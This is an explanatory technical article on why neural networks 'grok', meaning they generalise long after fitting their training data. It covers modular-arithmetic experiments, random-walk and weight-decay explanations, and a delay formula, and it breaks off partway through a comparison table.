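# Why neural networks generalise late: gradient descent drifting to flat, small-weight solutions

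## What late generalisation is, and the terms needed to explain it

In grokking, a neural network fits its training data almost perfectly, performs near chance on new data for a long stretch of further training, and then begins to answer the new data correctly.

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights in small steps to lower the loss, a number that grows with the network's errors on a fixed set of training examples. A network can reach a low loss by storing the examples without learning the rule behind them, so researchers also test it on held-out examples not used in training. The network generalises if it succeeds on these. A memorising solution is a setting of the weights that fits only the training examples, and a generalising solution is one that succeeds on both sets. In grokking, training reaches a memorising solution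 first and a generalising one much later.

### The 2022 experiments

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) named and documented the effect in *Grokking*. Some later papers date the discovery to 2021, because the team presented a workshop version, *Grokking* (2021), at that year's ICLR, a machine-learning conference. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, to complete tables of arithmetic. A table lists every equation a ∘ b = c for some operation ∘. Each number enters the network as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input shows that 5 lies between 4 and 6. The team trained each network on a random part of its table and held out the rest.

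Their best-known run used division modulo 97, where numbers wrap round at 97 as hours on a clock wrap round at 12. The network trained on half of the table, about 4,700 equations. Training accuracy came close to perfect in fewer than 1,000 steps. Held-out accuracy hardly moved before step 100,000 and reached the same level only near step 1,000,000. In between, the held-out loss rose for tens of thousands of steps before it fell, so anyone watching that curve would have had good reason to stop the run.

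The length of the delay depends heavily on how much of the table the network trains on. Power and colleagues measured this for products of permutations of five objects, a table of 14,400 entries. When the network trained on about 25–30% of the table, removing one percentage point of data raised the median time to generalise by 40–50%, while the time needed to fit the training data barely changed. With much larger training sets, accuracy on the training entries and accuracy on the held-out entries rose nearly together.

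They also compared ways of training on the permutation task. The most effective was weight decay, which shrinks every weight towards zero at each step. It more than halved the amount of data the network needed, compared with most of the alternatives. Adding random noise to the updates or to the weights also helped. When the training fraction was high, though, some networks generalised without weight decay or added noise. The million-step run, which a complete explanation must also cover, used no weight decay because the team wanted to show how late generalisation can begin.

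### The modular-addition testbed

Much of the later evidence comes from one experiment and its close variants. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a transformer on addition modulo 113, where 100 + 50 gives 37. The network has one layer of width 128, with 4 attention heads and 512 hidden units. The training set is 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, or about 3,830 examples. The optimiser, meaning the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, is AdamW with learning rate 0.001 and weight decay 1, and every step uses the whole training set. The network fits the training data early and generalises after roughly 10,000 steps.

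This task became a standard because researchers can read the generalising solution off the weights. Nanda and colleagues showed that the trained network places each number on a circle, at a handful of frequencies, and adds two numbers by adding their angles through trigonometric identities. A memorising solution has no such structure, so researchers can tell the two apart by examining the network as well as by comparing test scores. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, used the same task with one-layer transformers and AdamW, and *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) still studies a transformer of exactly these dimensions. Some groups simplify the network, as in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026), which mostly replaces the transformer with a plain two-layer network.

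Late generalisation occurs only in a fairly narrow range of settings. Nanda and colleagues saw it when they trained on 30–50% of the pairs. The network generalised at once when trained on 60% or more, and had not generalised after 40,000 steps when trained on 10% or 20%. The timing also depends on the modulus. With modulus 53, which gives far fewer pairs to memorise, the network never generalised at weight decay 1 but did at 5. With modulus 401, it generalised immediately at every weight decay they tried.

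Networks generalise later when weight decay is weaker. *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking* (2026) trained networks on addition and multiplication together. Addition generalised after about 13,000 steps at decay 1, about 28,000 at 0.3 and about 98,000 at 0.1, but did not generalise at zero. In one-layer transformers, *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) fitted the delay as proportional to weight decay to the power −1.02, which is close to inverse proportion. But *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) found that if weight decay is too strong, all the weights collapse to zero and the network learns nothing.

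Nanda and colleagues' networks did not generalise without weight decay, which seems to conflict with the 2022 run. In their tests, dropout, which switches off random hidden units during training, worked in place of weight decay, so their networks needed some form of regularisation, a general name for pressures that favour simpler solutions. Varma and colleagues concede that networks can generalise without weight decay, though more slowly, and that their own theory does not explain this.

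### Weight space and the zero-loss set

The explanations treat training as movement through weight space. A network with two weights is a point on a plane, and a network with 227,000 weights, roughly the size of the testbed transformer, is a point in a space of 227,000 dimensions. The training loss gives every point a height, and the resulting surface is the loss landscape. The gradient is the list of the landscape's slopes at a point, one per weight. It points uphill, so training steps go in the opposite direction.

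A toy model shows why a landscape can have many lowest points. Suppose a model computes w₁a + w₂b from two inputs a and b, and must learn addition from a single training example, 1 + 1 = 2. Every pair of weights with w₁ + w₂ = 2 fits that example exactly. These pairs form a line, and moving along it doesn't change the training loss. The line is the model's zero-loss set, the set of all weight settings whose training loss is zero or negligible. (Some papers call it the optimal manifold or the zero-loss manifold.) At the point (1, 1), the model adds correctly for all inputs. At (3, −1), it still gets 1 + 1 right but gives 1 for 1 + 2. The first point is a generalising solution and the second a memorising one, though both have zero training loss.

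Cooper (2018), in *The loss landscape of overparameterized neural networks*, proved a general version. It covers a network with n weights, one output, a smooth response to its inputs and a squared-error loss, trained on d examples, with n larger than d. Each example imposes one equation on the weights and so removes one dimension. If the network can fit the data exactly, the zero-loss set is generically a smooth surface of n − d dimensions.

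The theorem does not guarantee a surface for the testbed network. As Cooper remarks, each example counts once per output in a network with several outputs. The testbed network has 113 outputs, so its 3,830 training examples give about 433,000 equations, more than its 227,000 weights. However, the settings with perfect training accuracy still fill whole regions of weight space. To classify correctly, the network only has to give the right answer a higher score than each wrong one, and a small enough change to the weights breaks none of these inequalities. The definition includes the words "or negligible" because the usual loss for such tasks, cross-entropy, never reaches zero. It depends on the probability that the network gives to the right answer, and only gets closer to zero as the network grows more confident.

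These regions almost certainly contain memorising solutions. Power and colleagues replaced the answers in up to 3,000 training equations with wrong ones, and every network still reached 100% training accuracy.

### Norm, curvature and sharpness

The weight norm is the square root of the sum of the squared weights, which is the distance from the origin in weight space. In the toy model, (1, 1) has norm 1.41 and (3, −1) has norm 3.16. The point (1, 1) is the closest to the origin on the zero-loss line, so a pull towards zero would bring the model to the correct rule if the training loss kept the weights on that line. This depends on the correct rule having the smallest norm on the line. If the task were to return twice the first number, the correct weights would be (2, 0), which also fit the training example, but the same pull would move the model away from them.

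Sharpness is how fast the training loss rises when the weights are perturbed, and at a flat solution it rises slowly. Researchers usually measure sharpness with the Hessian, H, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Each entry gives how quickly the slope along one weight changes as another weight changes, and the eigenvalues give the curvature of the loss along a set of perpendicular directions. Where the loss is zero, its slope is also zero, so a small change δ in the weights raises the loss by approximately ½ δᵀHδ. Directions along the zero-loss set have eigenvalue zero. In Cooper's setting, n − d eigenvalues are zero and the other d are positive.

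The addition model has the same Hessian everywhere, so all its solutions are equally flat. Flatness does vary between the solutions of a model that computes w₁w₂x. With squared-error loss and one training example, x = 1 with target 1, the zero-loss set is the curve w₁w₂ = 1, and the largest Hessian eigenvalue on that curve is 2(w₁² + w₂²). This is 4 at (1, 1) and about 32 at (4, ¼). A displacement of 0.1 in the steepest direction raises the loss by about 0.02 at the first point and 0.16 at the second, although the model computes the same function at both. Here the sharpness is exactly twice the squared weight norm, so the flattest solutions also have the smallest weights. Real networks need not follow this formula, but even a partial overlap between flatness and small weights would make it hard to tell from an experiment which one caused generalisation. Power and colleagues measured sharpness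 on the permutation task and found that the flatter networks tended to be the ones that had generalised.

### Gradient descent, SGD and AdamW

Plain gradient descent computes the gradient g on the full training set and applies

w ← w − ηg,

where η is the learning rate. Stochastic gradient descent, or SGD, uses the same formula but estimates g from a small random batch of examples. Gradient noise is the random part of such an update; noisy labels can also produce it. Full-batch training with fixed labels has no noise of this sort, and the standard testbed trains in exactly this way.

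Weight decay adds a shrinking factor:

w ← (1 − ηλ)w − ηg,

with λ for its strength. A decay of 1 sounds drastic, but the common software library PyTorch multiplies it by the learning rate, as *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling* (2026) sets out. In the testbed each weight therefore keeps 99.9% of its value per step. If the gradient did nothing, the weights would halve about every 700 steps.

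Adam, an adaptive optimiser, changes the gradient part of the update. It keeps a running average m of recent gradients and a running average v of their squares, separately for each weight, and moves by ηm/(√v + ε), where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. AdamW is Adam with weight decay in its direct form:

w ← (1 − ηλ)w − ηm/(√v + ε).

Loshchilov and Hutter (2017) introduced AdamW in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization* after noticing that two common ways of keeping weights small differ under Adam. One shrinks the weights directly, and the other adds a penalty proportional to the squared weight norm to the loss. For SGD the two are equivalent once the penalty is scaled by the learning rate. Adam, however, divides the penalty's gradient by √v, so weights with a history of large gradients shrink less than the others. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* needed roughly a thousand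 times more weight decay under AdamW to reproduce its Adam results, so decay strengths from different papers are not comparable unless the optimiser is the same.

Papers often use these names loosely. Power and colleagues suggest that "noise from SGD" may cause late generalisation, but every training variant they list uses Adam or AdamW. Nanda and colleagues describe their method as full-batch gradient descent "using the AdamW optimizer". *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026) trains one of its transformers with "full-batch SGD" without momentum, which is plain gradient descent because using the full batch removes the randomness. The choice of optimiser affects what we can conclude from a result. *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay* (2026) points out that the existing theory of training after memorisation covers SGD with weight decay, whereas the standard experiments use AdamW.

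### The puzzle

Once a network fits its training data, the gradient of the training loss is almost zero. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, describe a valley of overfitting solutions where the weights therefore stay where they are unless some form of regularisation moves them. With a squared-error loss, the gradient is exactly zero wherever the loss is zero. With cross-entropy, a small gradient remains, but a network can keep lowering the loss just by scaling up its outputs, as Varma and colleagues note, and scaling alone doesn't correct its wrong answers on held-out data. Adam divides its steps by the typical size of past gradients, so if all gradients become a thousand times smaller, its steps stay about the same length until the gradients are so small that the constant ε dominates the divisor. A vanishing gradient therefore doesn't stop Adam as it would plain gradient descent,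 but it gives no reason to expect Adam's steps to lead to a useful solution.

An explanation of grokking must account for what moves the weights once the training loss is near zero, and why they end up at a generalising solution when many memorising solutions fit the data equally well. One candidate cause is gradient noise, which would move the weights randomly along the zero-loss set until they reach flatter regions, where generalising solutions lie. The other is weight decay, which would slowly shrink the weight norm to a value at which generalising solutions are common.

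## January 2022: training as a random walk among solutions that fit the data

In a January 2022 blog post, the machine-learning researcher Beren Millidge proposed that after a network has fitted its training data, it moves at random among the solutions that fit until it reaches one that generalises. He described the post as speculative intuition, said the subject was not his speciality, and ran no experiments. Nanda and colleagues later cited his explanation and said their own results contradicted it.

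### The argument

Millidge considers a network with far more weights than it needs to fit its training data. He supposes that its zero-loss solutions form one connected surface, so the weights can move between any two solutions without raising the training loss. Training starts at a random point in weight space and descends until it reaches this surface. Most of the surface consists of solutions that memorise the data, so the first solution training reaches is almost certainly one of them.

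People usually stop training at this stage. If they continue, the training loss gives the weights almost no direction, but gradient noise still moves them across the surface by diffusion. Eventually the weights drift into one of the regions that contain generalising solutions, and held-out accuracy jumps.

Diffusion is slow, which is consistent with the long delay before generalisation. The steps of a random walk partly cancel out, so its typical distance from the start grows only with the square root of the number of steps, and going ten times as far takes about a hundred times as long.

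### How the zero-loss set changes with network size

The argument depends on the zero-loss set being a connected surface, and Millidge thinks this is true only for large networks. If a network has too few weights to fit the data, the set is empty. The network can't memorise the examples, so it learns a rule that comes close to most of them, and it generalises to some extent from the start. With just enough weights, the set is a single point, and the network's outputs may vary wildly between the examples it fits. With a few more weights, the set consists of scattered islands, separated by settings with a higher loss. Training reaches a nearby island, and the noise is too weak to move the weights to another, so the network should stay overfitted however long training lasts.

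In still larger networks, the islands of solutions grow and merge. In the limit of infinite width, the set of solutions passes so close to every starting point that training hardly has to move the weights. Millidge notes that networks in this limit tend to generalise worse than finite ones, so there may be a best size.

The dimension of the solution set for linear equations is unknowns minus equations, not equations minus unknowns as the post says. In the two-weight addition model, for instance, one training example leaves a line of solutions. Linear equations also never produce islands, because their solution sets are always in one piece.

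The model that computes w₁w₂x does have islands. Its zero-loss set, w₁w₂ = 1, is a curve with two branches, one where both weights are positive and one where both are negative. Any path between the branches must cross a point where w₁w₂ = 0 and the squared error is 1. Now add two weights, so the model computes (w₁w₂ + w₃w₄)x. The weights can then follow the path (cos θ, cos θ, sin θ, sin θ) from (1, 1, 0, 0) through (0, 0, 1, 1) to (−1, −1, 0, 0), and the loss stays at zero because cos²θ + sin²θ = 1. The extra weights connect the islands, as Millidge expected, though this toy case doesn't show how large a real network must be for this to happen.

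A small network may fail to generalise for reasons other than being stranded on an island. In *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*, Ootani (2026) trained a transformer with only 11,856 weights to compute ab + cd modulo 10. It generalised in none of ten runs when trained on about 8% of the 10,000 possible inputs, but learned the task almost perfectly when trained on 40%, so it was not too small for the task. The failures at 8% could be due to stranding, but the comparison doesn't settle whether islands exist. More examples add equations, which should break up the zero-loss set further and make stranding worse, but they also eliminate many memorising solutions, so a random search would have fewer wrong places to visit.

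Among larger networks, size has little effect on the time to generalise. In *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, Kataria (2026) trained 384 configurations of a network with two hidden layers on modular addition and division. Doubling the width shortened the time to generalise by a factor of about 1.2, while doubling the share of data used for training shortened it by a factor of about 4. The smallest network had about 100,000 weights, so all of them may have been large enough to have a connected surface.

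### Training as sampling

Markov chain Monte Carlo methods sample from probability distributions that are too complicated to sample directly. They use a random walk whose rules make it eventually spend time in each region in proportion to that region's probability. The walk first needs a "burn-in" period to reach the region where most of the probability lies, and then explores it. Millidge saw the same two stages in grokking, where the network first fits the data and then explores the zero-loss set.

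To say what distribution SGD would be sampling, he used Bayes' rule,

p(w | D) ∝ p(D | w) p(w).

Here the prior p(w) is how plausible the weights w are before we see the data D, and the posterior p(w | D) is how plausible they are afterwards. If the prior is flat, so that all weights are equally plausible, and only weights with perfect predictions are compatible with the data, then the posterior is spread evenly over the zero-loss set. On this reading, SGD samples from that posterior.

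An even spread is impossible if the zero-loss set extends to infinity, as it does in both toy models. An undirected walk along an endless line has no long-run distribution, and in many dimensions such a walk tends to move ever further from the origin. Weight decay removes this problem by adding a pull of −αw, which is the slope of the logarithm of a Gaussian (bell-shaped) prior centred on zero. The prior's variance is 1/α in Millidge's version, though for a physical random walk it also depends on the strength of the noise. Stronger decay narrows the prior, so the weights have less of the surface to explore. If the generalising solutions are near the origin, the weights should reach one sooner, which would explain why weight decay helped so much in Power and colleagues' experiments.

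Millidge also used the analogy to propose a way to shorten the delay, which was to try more efficient samplers on neural networks. Plain random walks are inefficient, and statisticians have better methods, such as Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which gives the moving point momentum so that it doubles back less often. *How to explain grokking* (Kozyrev, 2024) later returned to the physical side of the analogy, modelling SGD as Brownian motion and comparing it to the random walk that chemists use to describe reactions.

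### Why good solutions might lie near the origin

For the sampling picture to explain why weight decay helps, generalising solutions must have small weights. Millidge's reason for expecting small weights comes from Solomonoff induction, an idealised method for predicting a string of bits by considering every program that could have produced it. A string of a thousand 1s can come from a short program that prints 1 a thousand times, or from any of a huge number of longer programs that also do irrelevant things. Because the number of possible programs grows exponentially with their length, the method gives each program a prior that shrinks exponentially with its length.

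Millidge compares large weights to long programs. If each of n weights can be as large as M, the volume of weight space grows as Mⁿ, and he expects most of the extra settings that fit the data to do so by accident. A prior that favours small weights would correct for this. He adds that data between 0 and 1 are unlikely to come from a rule with weights of 10²⁰⁰.

This argument is weak because weight norm does not measure a function's complexity the way length measures a program's. In the toy models, weight settings with different norms can compute the same function, and the solution with the smallest norm can be wrong. Whether generalising solutions have smaller weights than memorising ones depends on the network and the task, so it has to be measured.

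Millidge also worried that the Gaussian prior might be too mild to offset the growth in volume, but it eventually outweighs that growth because it falls faster than any power of the distance from the origin. With n weights and a standard deviation of σ, the two effects balance at a distance of about σ√n, or about 476σ for a network with 227,000 weights. Almost all of the prior's probability lies in a thin shell at that distance, and very little lies near the origin. The explanation of October 2022 also places generalising solutions near a sphere, but for different reasons.

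### Why would the weights stay?

If SGD samples the zero-loss set evenly, it should spend time in each region in proportion to that region's volume. Millidge assumed that most of the set consists of memorising solutions. If generalising solutions made up 1% of it, the network would generalise 1% of the time, and its held-out accuracy would soon fall again after the weights reached a generalising region. Held-out accuracy rarely falls this way in networks that have grokked.

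The same difficulty came up in an early online forum discussion about grokking. Mingard and colleagues had argued that SGD finds each function about as often as rejection sampling would, where rejection sampling means drawing weights at random and keeping only the draws that fit the training data. One commenter thought grokking was evidence against this view. If the generalising solution is simpler than the memorising one, random draws should find it first. If it isn't simpler, they might find it occasionally but would go straight back to memorising. To resolve this, the commenter suggested that in small networks SGD might start with memorising solutions, because they are easier to reach, and wander before jumping to a simpler solution and staying there.

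Another participant replied that people were taking the comparison too seriously. Mingard and colleagues claimed only a first-order match, with deviations that depend on the optimiser and its settings. The grokking tasks are also unusual because one generalising answer has a far higher prior than everything else.

That memorisation comes before generalisation is less of a problem for Millidge's account than for rejection sampling. Each random draw is independent of the last, but a random walk starts where training left the weights, so it can visit memorising solutions first even if generalising ones fill most of the volume. For the walk to stay among generalising solutions, either they must fill nearly all the volume that the weights can reach, which contradicts Millidge's assumption, or something must keep the weights there. In *Addendum to Grokking Grokking* (2023), Millidge conceded that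 his first post gave no reason for the walk to head towards generalising regions or remain in them, and proposed that gradient noise pushes the weights towards flatter parts of the zero-loss set.

### The spread of waiting times

If the weights move at random among solutions that fit the data, the delay between fitting the data and generalising should vary widely from run to run. Suppose that at every step the weights have the same small chance p of entering a generalising region, however long training has already run. The delay then has a mean of 1/p steps and a standard deviation almost as large, so its coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) is close to 100%. With a mean delay of 10,000 steps, about one network in ten would generalise within 1,000 steps of fitting the data, and one in twenty would need more than 30,000.

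Diffusion has some memory, because weights that start far from a generalising region need time to reach it. The waiting times can still vary widely. For a random walk from the closed end of a corridor to the exit at the other, the standard deviation of the exit time is 82% of its mean.

Repeated grokking runs agree much more closely. Kataria trained ten of the configurations with five random seeds each, the numbers that fix the random choices in a run. The coefficient of variation in the time to generalise had a median of 8% and a maximum of 18%. For five memoryless waiting times, it would be that low less than once in 400 attempts, but it was for all ten groups. Kataria measured time from the start of training, including the time needed to fit the data, so these figures could understate the variation in the delay itself. But *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay*, which predicts only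 the delay after fitting, still puts the variation between repeated runs at about 20%.

Kataria also fitted a Weibull distribution to 356 runs to estimate how the chance of generalising changes during training. Its shape parameter would be 1 for a memoryless process, and the fit gave 1.4, meaning the chance rises moderately with time. This is weaker evidence than the repeated runs, because every run in the fit had different settings.

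Kataria's networks trained on the full batch, so they had no gradient noise to drive a random walk. Their regular timing shows that grokking can happen without a random search, but not what noise does when it is present. Ootani used batches of 16 examples. In ten runs on addition modulo 10, held-out accuracy rose after 320 to 760 passes through the training data, so the slowest run took about 2.4 times as long as the fastest. If the waiting times were memoryless, the longest of ten would usually be more than twenty times the shortest. However, Ootani's networks began to generalise soon after they started fitting the data, so there was almost no plateau during which a random walk could happen.

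Some plateaus vary more in length between runs. *Marginals Before Conditionals* (2026) reports coefficients of variation from 22% to 71%, with a median of 31%, on a related task that may not count as grokking. It attributes the variation to the time needed to escape a saddle, a point where the loss landscape slopes down in only a few directions. With three runs per setting, even memoryless waiting times would often give a coefficient of 71% or less.

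A wide spread wouldn't prove that the search was random, either. In *Grokking phase transitions in learning local rules with gradient descent*, Žunkovič and Ilievski (2022) solved a model in which the whole spread comes from the training data. Its inputs are numbers in two classes with a gap between them, and the model learns only where to put the boundary. Gradient descent moves the boundary smoothly towards its final position. Training accuracy becomes perfect when the boundary passes the last misclassified training example, and held-out accuracy becomes perfect when the boundary enters the gap. The delay between the two depends on which examples are in the training set, so it varies from run to run even though no step is random.

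### A million runs on the parity task

Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022, *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*) tested whether networks learn by random search, using a task that seems to require it. Each input is a string of n bits, written as +1 or −1, and the answer is the product of k of them, which the network has to identify. When k = 3, a guess with two of the three bits right correlates with the answers no better than one that is completely wrong, so a learner that guesses subsets gets no signal when it is close. With n = 50 and k = 3, there are 19,600 possible subsets.

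If SGD tried subsets at random, the first step would be the most likely time for a run to succeed. In a million training runs, the team saw no successes near the start, and no run finished much faster than the median. When they trained repeatedly from the same initial weights with different batches of examples, the finishing times were close together, so most of the variation came from the initial weights and little from gradient noise.

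The time networks took to learn the task levelled off as they grew wider. If separate parts of a network were searching independently, doubling its width should have roughly halved that time. Even a network with a single unit, using a sine function, could learn the task, so learning did not depend on surplus weights.

In these experiments the network trained on new examples at every step, so it had no fixed training set to memorise and no set of zero-loss solutions of the kind Millidge describes. The team did see grokking when they used a fixed, limited training set with weight decay, but the million runs used new examples. Those runs are strong evidence that a long plateau can end without a blind search, but only indirect evidence about what happens after memorisation.

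Ootani found that changing the number of processor threads changed whether the network generalised in 49 of 300 matched pairs of runs, although the overall success rate stayed about the same. The number of threads affects only the order in which the computer adds numbers, and therefore how it rounds them. Such tiny disturbances can evidently decide the outcome of a borderline run, but this does not show that noise finds the solution.

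### Progress before the jump

On the parity task, the gradient points towards the right bits from the beginning. Barak and colleagues explain this with a single unit whose initial weights are all 1, so that it responds when most of the bits are +1. If four bits matter, the gradient for each one depends on how well a majority vote over all the bits correlates with the product of the other three. The gradient for each irrelevant bit depends on the vote's correlation with the product of that bit and all four relevant ones. The majority vote correlates more strongly with the product of fewer bits, so the gradients for the relevant bits are slightly larger, and training can build on this difference step by step.

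The accuracy shows almost none of this progress. For a simplified network trained without noise, Barak and colleagues proved that the error is at least 49% for nearly all the time before the network succeeds, compared with 50% for guessing. In their experiments, though, they could track the progress by measuring how far the most-changed weight had moved from its starting value.

Nanda and colleagues found hidden progress in grokking itself. Their trained network adds numbers using five frequencies, which they used to define two measures. The restricted loss is the network's loss when they keep only the part of its output at those frequencies. The excluded loss is its loss on the training examples when they remove that part. The removal should barely affect a network that relies on memorisation, but should make one that relies on the trigonometric method perform much worse.

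The network memorised the training data in about 1,400 steps. Between steps 1,400 and 9,400, its ordinary training and held-out losses stayed flat, but the excluded loss rose and the restricted loss began to fall. So the network was gradually switching to the trigonometric method even on examples it had already memorised. The sudden drop in held-out loss came later, between steps 9,400 and 14,000, while the network was losing what remained of the memorised solution.

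The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that researchers usually derive such measures from a finished network and then apply them to earlier stages of training. This calls for some caution, because even a random path eventually approaches its own end point. But Nanda and colleagues measured more than closeness to the final weights. Thousands of steps before held-out accuracy rose, the network was already relying more and more on the frequencies to fit the training examples, and an undirected walk gives no reason to expect such a steady change. They also trained on the full batch, so gradient noise could not have caused it. The sum of the squared weights fell throughout the same period, and they concluded that weight decay was probably driving the change.

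## October 2022: generalising solutions near a sphere in weight space

Nine months after Millidge's post, Liu and colleagues proposed that weight decay brings the network to a generalising solution. They claimed that generalising solutions lie mostly near a sphere in weight space, centred on the origin with radius w_c, and that memorising solutions fill the region outside it. A network that starts outside the sphere quickly reaches a nearby memorising solution. Weight decay then slowly pulls the weights inwards, and the network generalises when they reach the sphere. In the published version, they called this "a cause" of grokking in the abstract but still "the cause" in the main text. They added that their conclusions did not necessarily contradict Millidge's random walk.

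### The reduced loss

Nobody can draw a landscape with hundreds of thousands of dimensions, so Liu and colleagues reduced it to a graph with a single horizontal axis, the weight norm w. Every setting of the weights, θ, has a norm and a direction from the origin. For each norm they looked for the direction with the lowest training loss:

θ*(w) = the θ with the lowest training loss among all θ of norm w.

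The reduced training loss at w is the training loss of the weights θ*(w), and the reduced test loss is their loss on held-out examples.

To find θ*(w), they trained the network and rescaled all the weights after every step to bring the norm back to w. They treated the point where training settled as the minimum, though they admit this is generally not true for neural networks, because training can get stuck in a local minimum that isn't the lowest.

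The held-out examples play no part in choosing θ*(w), so a high reduced test loss means only that the solutions training finds at that norm generalise badly. Generalising solutions may still exist there. ReLU units pass on positive inputs and replace negative ones with zero. A network built from them, like the w₁w₂x model, computes the same function when one layer's weights are scaled up and the next layer's are scaled down by the same factor. If such a network has one generalising solution, it therefore has others at every larger norm. The sphere is better understood as the place where training tends to find generalising solutions.

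When the norm is very small, the network can't produce outputs varied enough to fit the training examples, so both losses are high. As the norm grows, the reduced training loss falls and then stays near zero, forming an L shape, because a network that can fit the data with moderate weights can usually also fit it with large ones. The reduced test loss falls to its lowest point near w_c and then rises again, forming a U. Liu and colleagues named this combination the LU mechanism. They describe the U as common in experiments but not provably universal. They mostly measured the rise at large norms without explaining it, and other researchers proposed explanations in 2023.

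Grokking depends on the region to the right of w_c, where the training curve is flat and the test curve is not. When training starts there, the training loss falls steeply within a few steps as the weights turn towards a direction that fits the data. After that, the gradient of the training loss no longer changes the norm, so the network stays at its memorising solution unless weight decay moves it inwards. With weak decay it generalises late, and with stronger decay it generalises sooner. A network that starts inside the sphere has to increase its norm to fit the data, so it reaches the sphere from the inside and generalises without a long delay. On this account, grokking is uncommon because ordinary initial weights usually have a norm no larger than w_c.

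### The delay formula

Suppose that the training loss is negligible once the network has fitted its data, so only weight decay changes the norm. If γ is the strength of the decay (λ in the update rules above), the norm shrinks at the rate dw/dt = −γw, and so

w(t) = w₀ exp(−γt),

where w₀ is the initial norm. The network generalises when w(t) = w_c, which happens at

t = ln(w₀/w_c) / γ.

Halving the decay doubles the delay, and at zero decay the delay is infinite. The initial norm matters less because the delay grows with its logarithm, so each doubling of w₀ adds the same amount of time. The formula treats time as continuous. With learning rate η and decoupled decay, each training step multiplies the weights by 1 − ηγ, so the delay is about ln(w₀/w_c) / (ηγ) steps.

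### The teacher-student experiment

Liu and colleagues first tested the formula on an artificial task in which a student network learns to imitate a teacher network from 100 examples. The teacher has random weights and turns five numbers into five others. Both networks have two hidden layers of 100 units each. The outputs are continuous, so the team counted an answer as correct if its error was below 0.01.

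They scaled the student's initial weights up or down and trained it for 100,000 steps. At half the standard norm, it generalised quickly with or without weight decay. At twice the standard norm, it failed to generalise without decay, but generalised late with a decay of γ = 0.03 and much sooner with γ = 1.

The reduced test loss was lowest at about the standard norm, so for the larger start w₀/w_c is about 2. The learning rate was 0.0003, which gives an estimated delay of

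ln 2 / (0.0003 × 0.03) ≈ 77,000 steps

at γ = 0.03, and about 2,300 steps at γ = 1. Both figures assume decoupled decay, although the paper names the optimiser for this experiment only as Adam. The results support the assumption. Had the team added decay as a penalty on the loss, Adam's division by √v would largely have cancelled γ once the training gradient faded. Their plot instead shows the time to 95% test accuracy falling in inverse proportion to γ between 0.03 and 1, while the time to 95% training accuracy doesn't depend on γ. The students at γ = 0.03 generalised within the 100,000 steps of the run, so an estimate of 77,000 is at least compatible with the plot.

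The sphere's position is less surprising because the teacher's weights have the standard norm, so the team had placed a perfect solution at about the norm where the test loss turned out to be lowest.

### Images, reviews and molecules

The same method produced late generalisation on more ordinary data. For MNIST, which has 60,000 training images of handwritten digits, Liu and colleagues mapped the reduced losses against the norm and the number of training images. With few images, the training error curve was L-shaped and the test error curve was U-shaped. With more images, the range of norms that generalised well widened until the two curves nearly matched.

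They therefore cut the training set to 1,000 images and enlarged the initial weights to produce grokking. They trained a three-layer network with AdamW and a squared-error loss. It fitted the training images quickly, but its test accuracy improved much later. As in Power and colleagues' experiments, the time to generalise rose sharply as the training set shrank towards a critical size.

A reviewer suspected that the squared-error loss was responsible, so the team repeated the experiment with cross-entropy. The good range of norms was wider, and they had to multiply the initial weights by 100 and use only 200 images. Test accuracy rose to 30–40% early, stayed there for a long time and then climbed to 75%. The final improvement was delayed, but the network had already learned something general before the plateau, since guessing would score only 10%.

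The effect was weaker still on IMDb, a set of 50,000 film reviews that the network had to label as positive or negative. With 1,000 reviews, initial weights six times the standard size and a weight decay of 1, an LSTM (a network that reads text one word at a time) fitted the training reviews within about 100 steps and began to generalise after about 1,000. With standard weights and no decay, it generalised early. This comparison changed both the initial weights and the decay, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the initial norm. With the full dataset, the training and test error curves had similar shapes, and the method could not produce a delay.

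The last dataset, QM9, consists of small molecules, and the network had to predict how easily an electric field distorts each molecule's electrons. When the network was trained on 200 molecules from initial weights three times the standard size, its test loss dropped sharply only after about 10,000 steps. There was no such delay when it started from standard weights. Both runs used zero weight decay, so the formula predicts that the first network would never generalise. Liu and colleagues inferred that there was some implicit regularisation, meaning regularisation that comes from the training process itself, but they did not identify it.

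### Modular addition

Networks trained on arithmetic can generalise late without enlarged weights. Using the one-layer transformer from the testbed, Liu and colleagues found that the weight norm rose while the network memorised, peaked during the period of overfitting, and then fell below its initial value as the network generalised. The reduced losses had the L and U shapes between 0.1 and 4 times the standard norm. Above that range, the training loss rose again, perhaps because such large weights are hard to train.

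They also varied the weight decay γ. The time to perfect test accuracy was inversely proportional to γ over roughly two orders of magnitude in both quantities. Some random seeds consistently took longer than others, but the inverse proportionality held for each.

In their most direct test, the team held the weight norm fixed. They scaled the initial weights to 0.8 of their standard size and rescaled them to that norm after every step. Training and test accuracy then rose almost together, so the delay nearly vanished. Because the team set the norm themselves, this result is evidence that the norm affects the delay, whereas the falling norm in ordinary runs could be a side effect of generalisation.

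The result has more than one possible explanation. A fixed norm also limits how far the network can lower its cross-entropy loss just by scaling up its outputs, and the constraint might work for that reason, whether or not 0.8 is a special radius. In a discussion of *Paper summary: Omnigrok* on the forum LessWrong, one member of the team wrote that it would be surprising if fixing the norm mattered much for training large language models.

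### Where the formula fits

The settings in these experiments allow a rough check of the formula beyond the teacher-student task. The table compares the time weight decay alone would take to shrink the norm enough with the time the networks took to generalise. The estimates assume decoupled decay and, for the first four rows, a w_c close to the standard norm. Because the norm first rises in modular addition, the estimate for that task instead uses Kataria's conjecture, based on a different network, that generalisation comes when the norm has fallen to 0.3–0.5 of its value at memorisation.

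| Experiment | Initial norm relative to standard | Decay γ | Steps needed if only decay acts | Steps observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher-student | 2 | 0.03 | 77,000 | under 100,000 |
| IMDb, 1,000 reviews | 6 | 1 | 1,800 | improvement begins near 1,000 |
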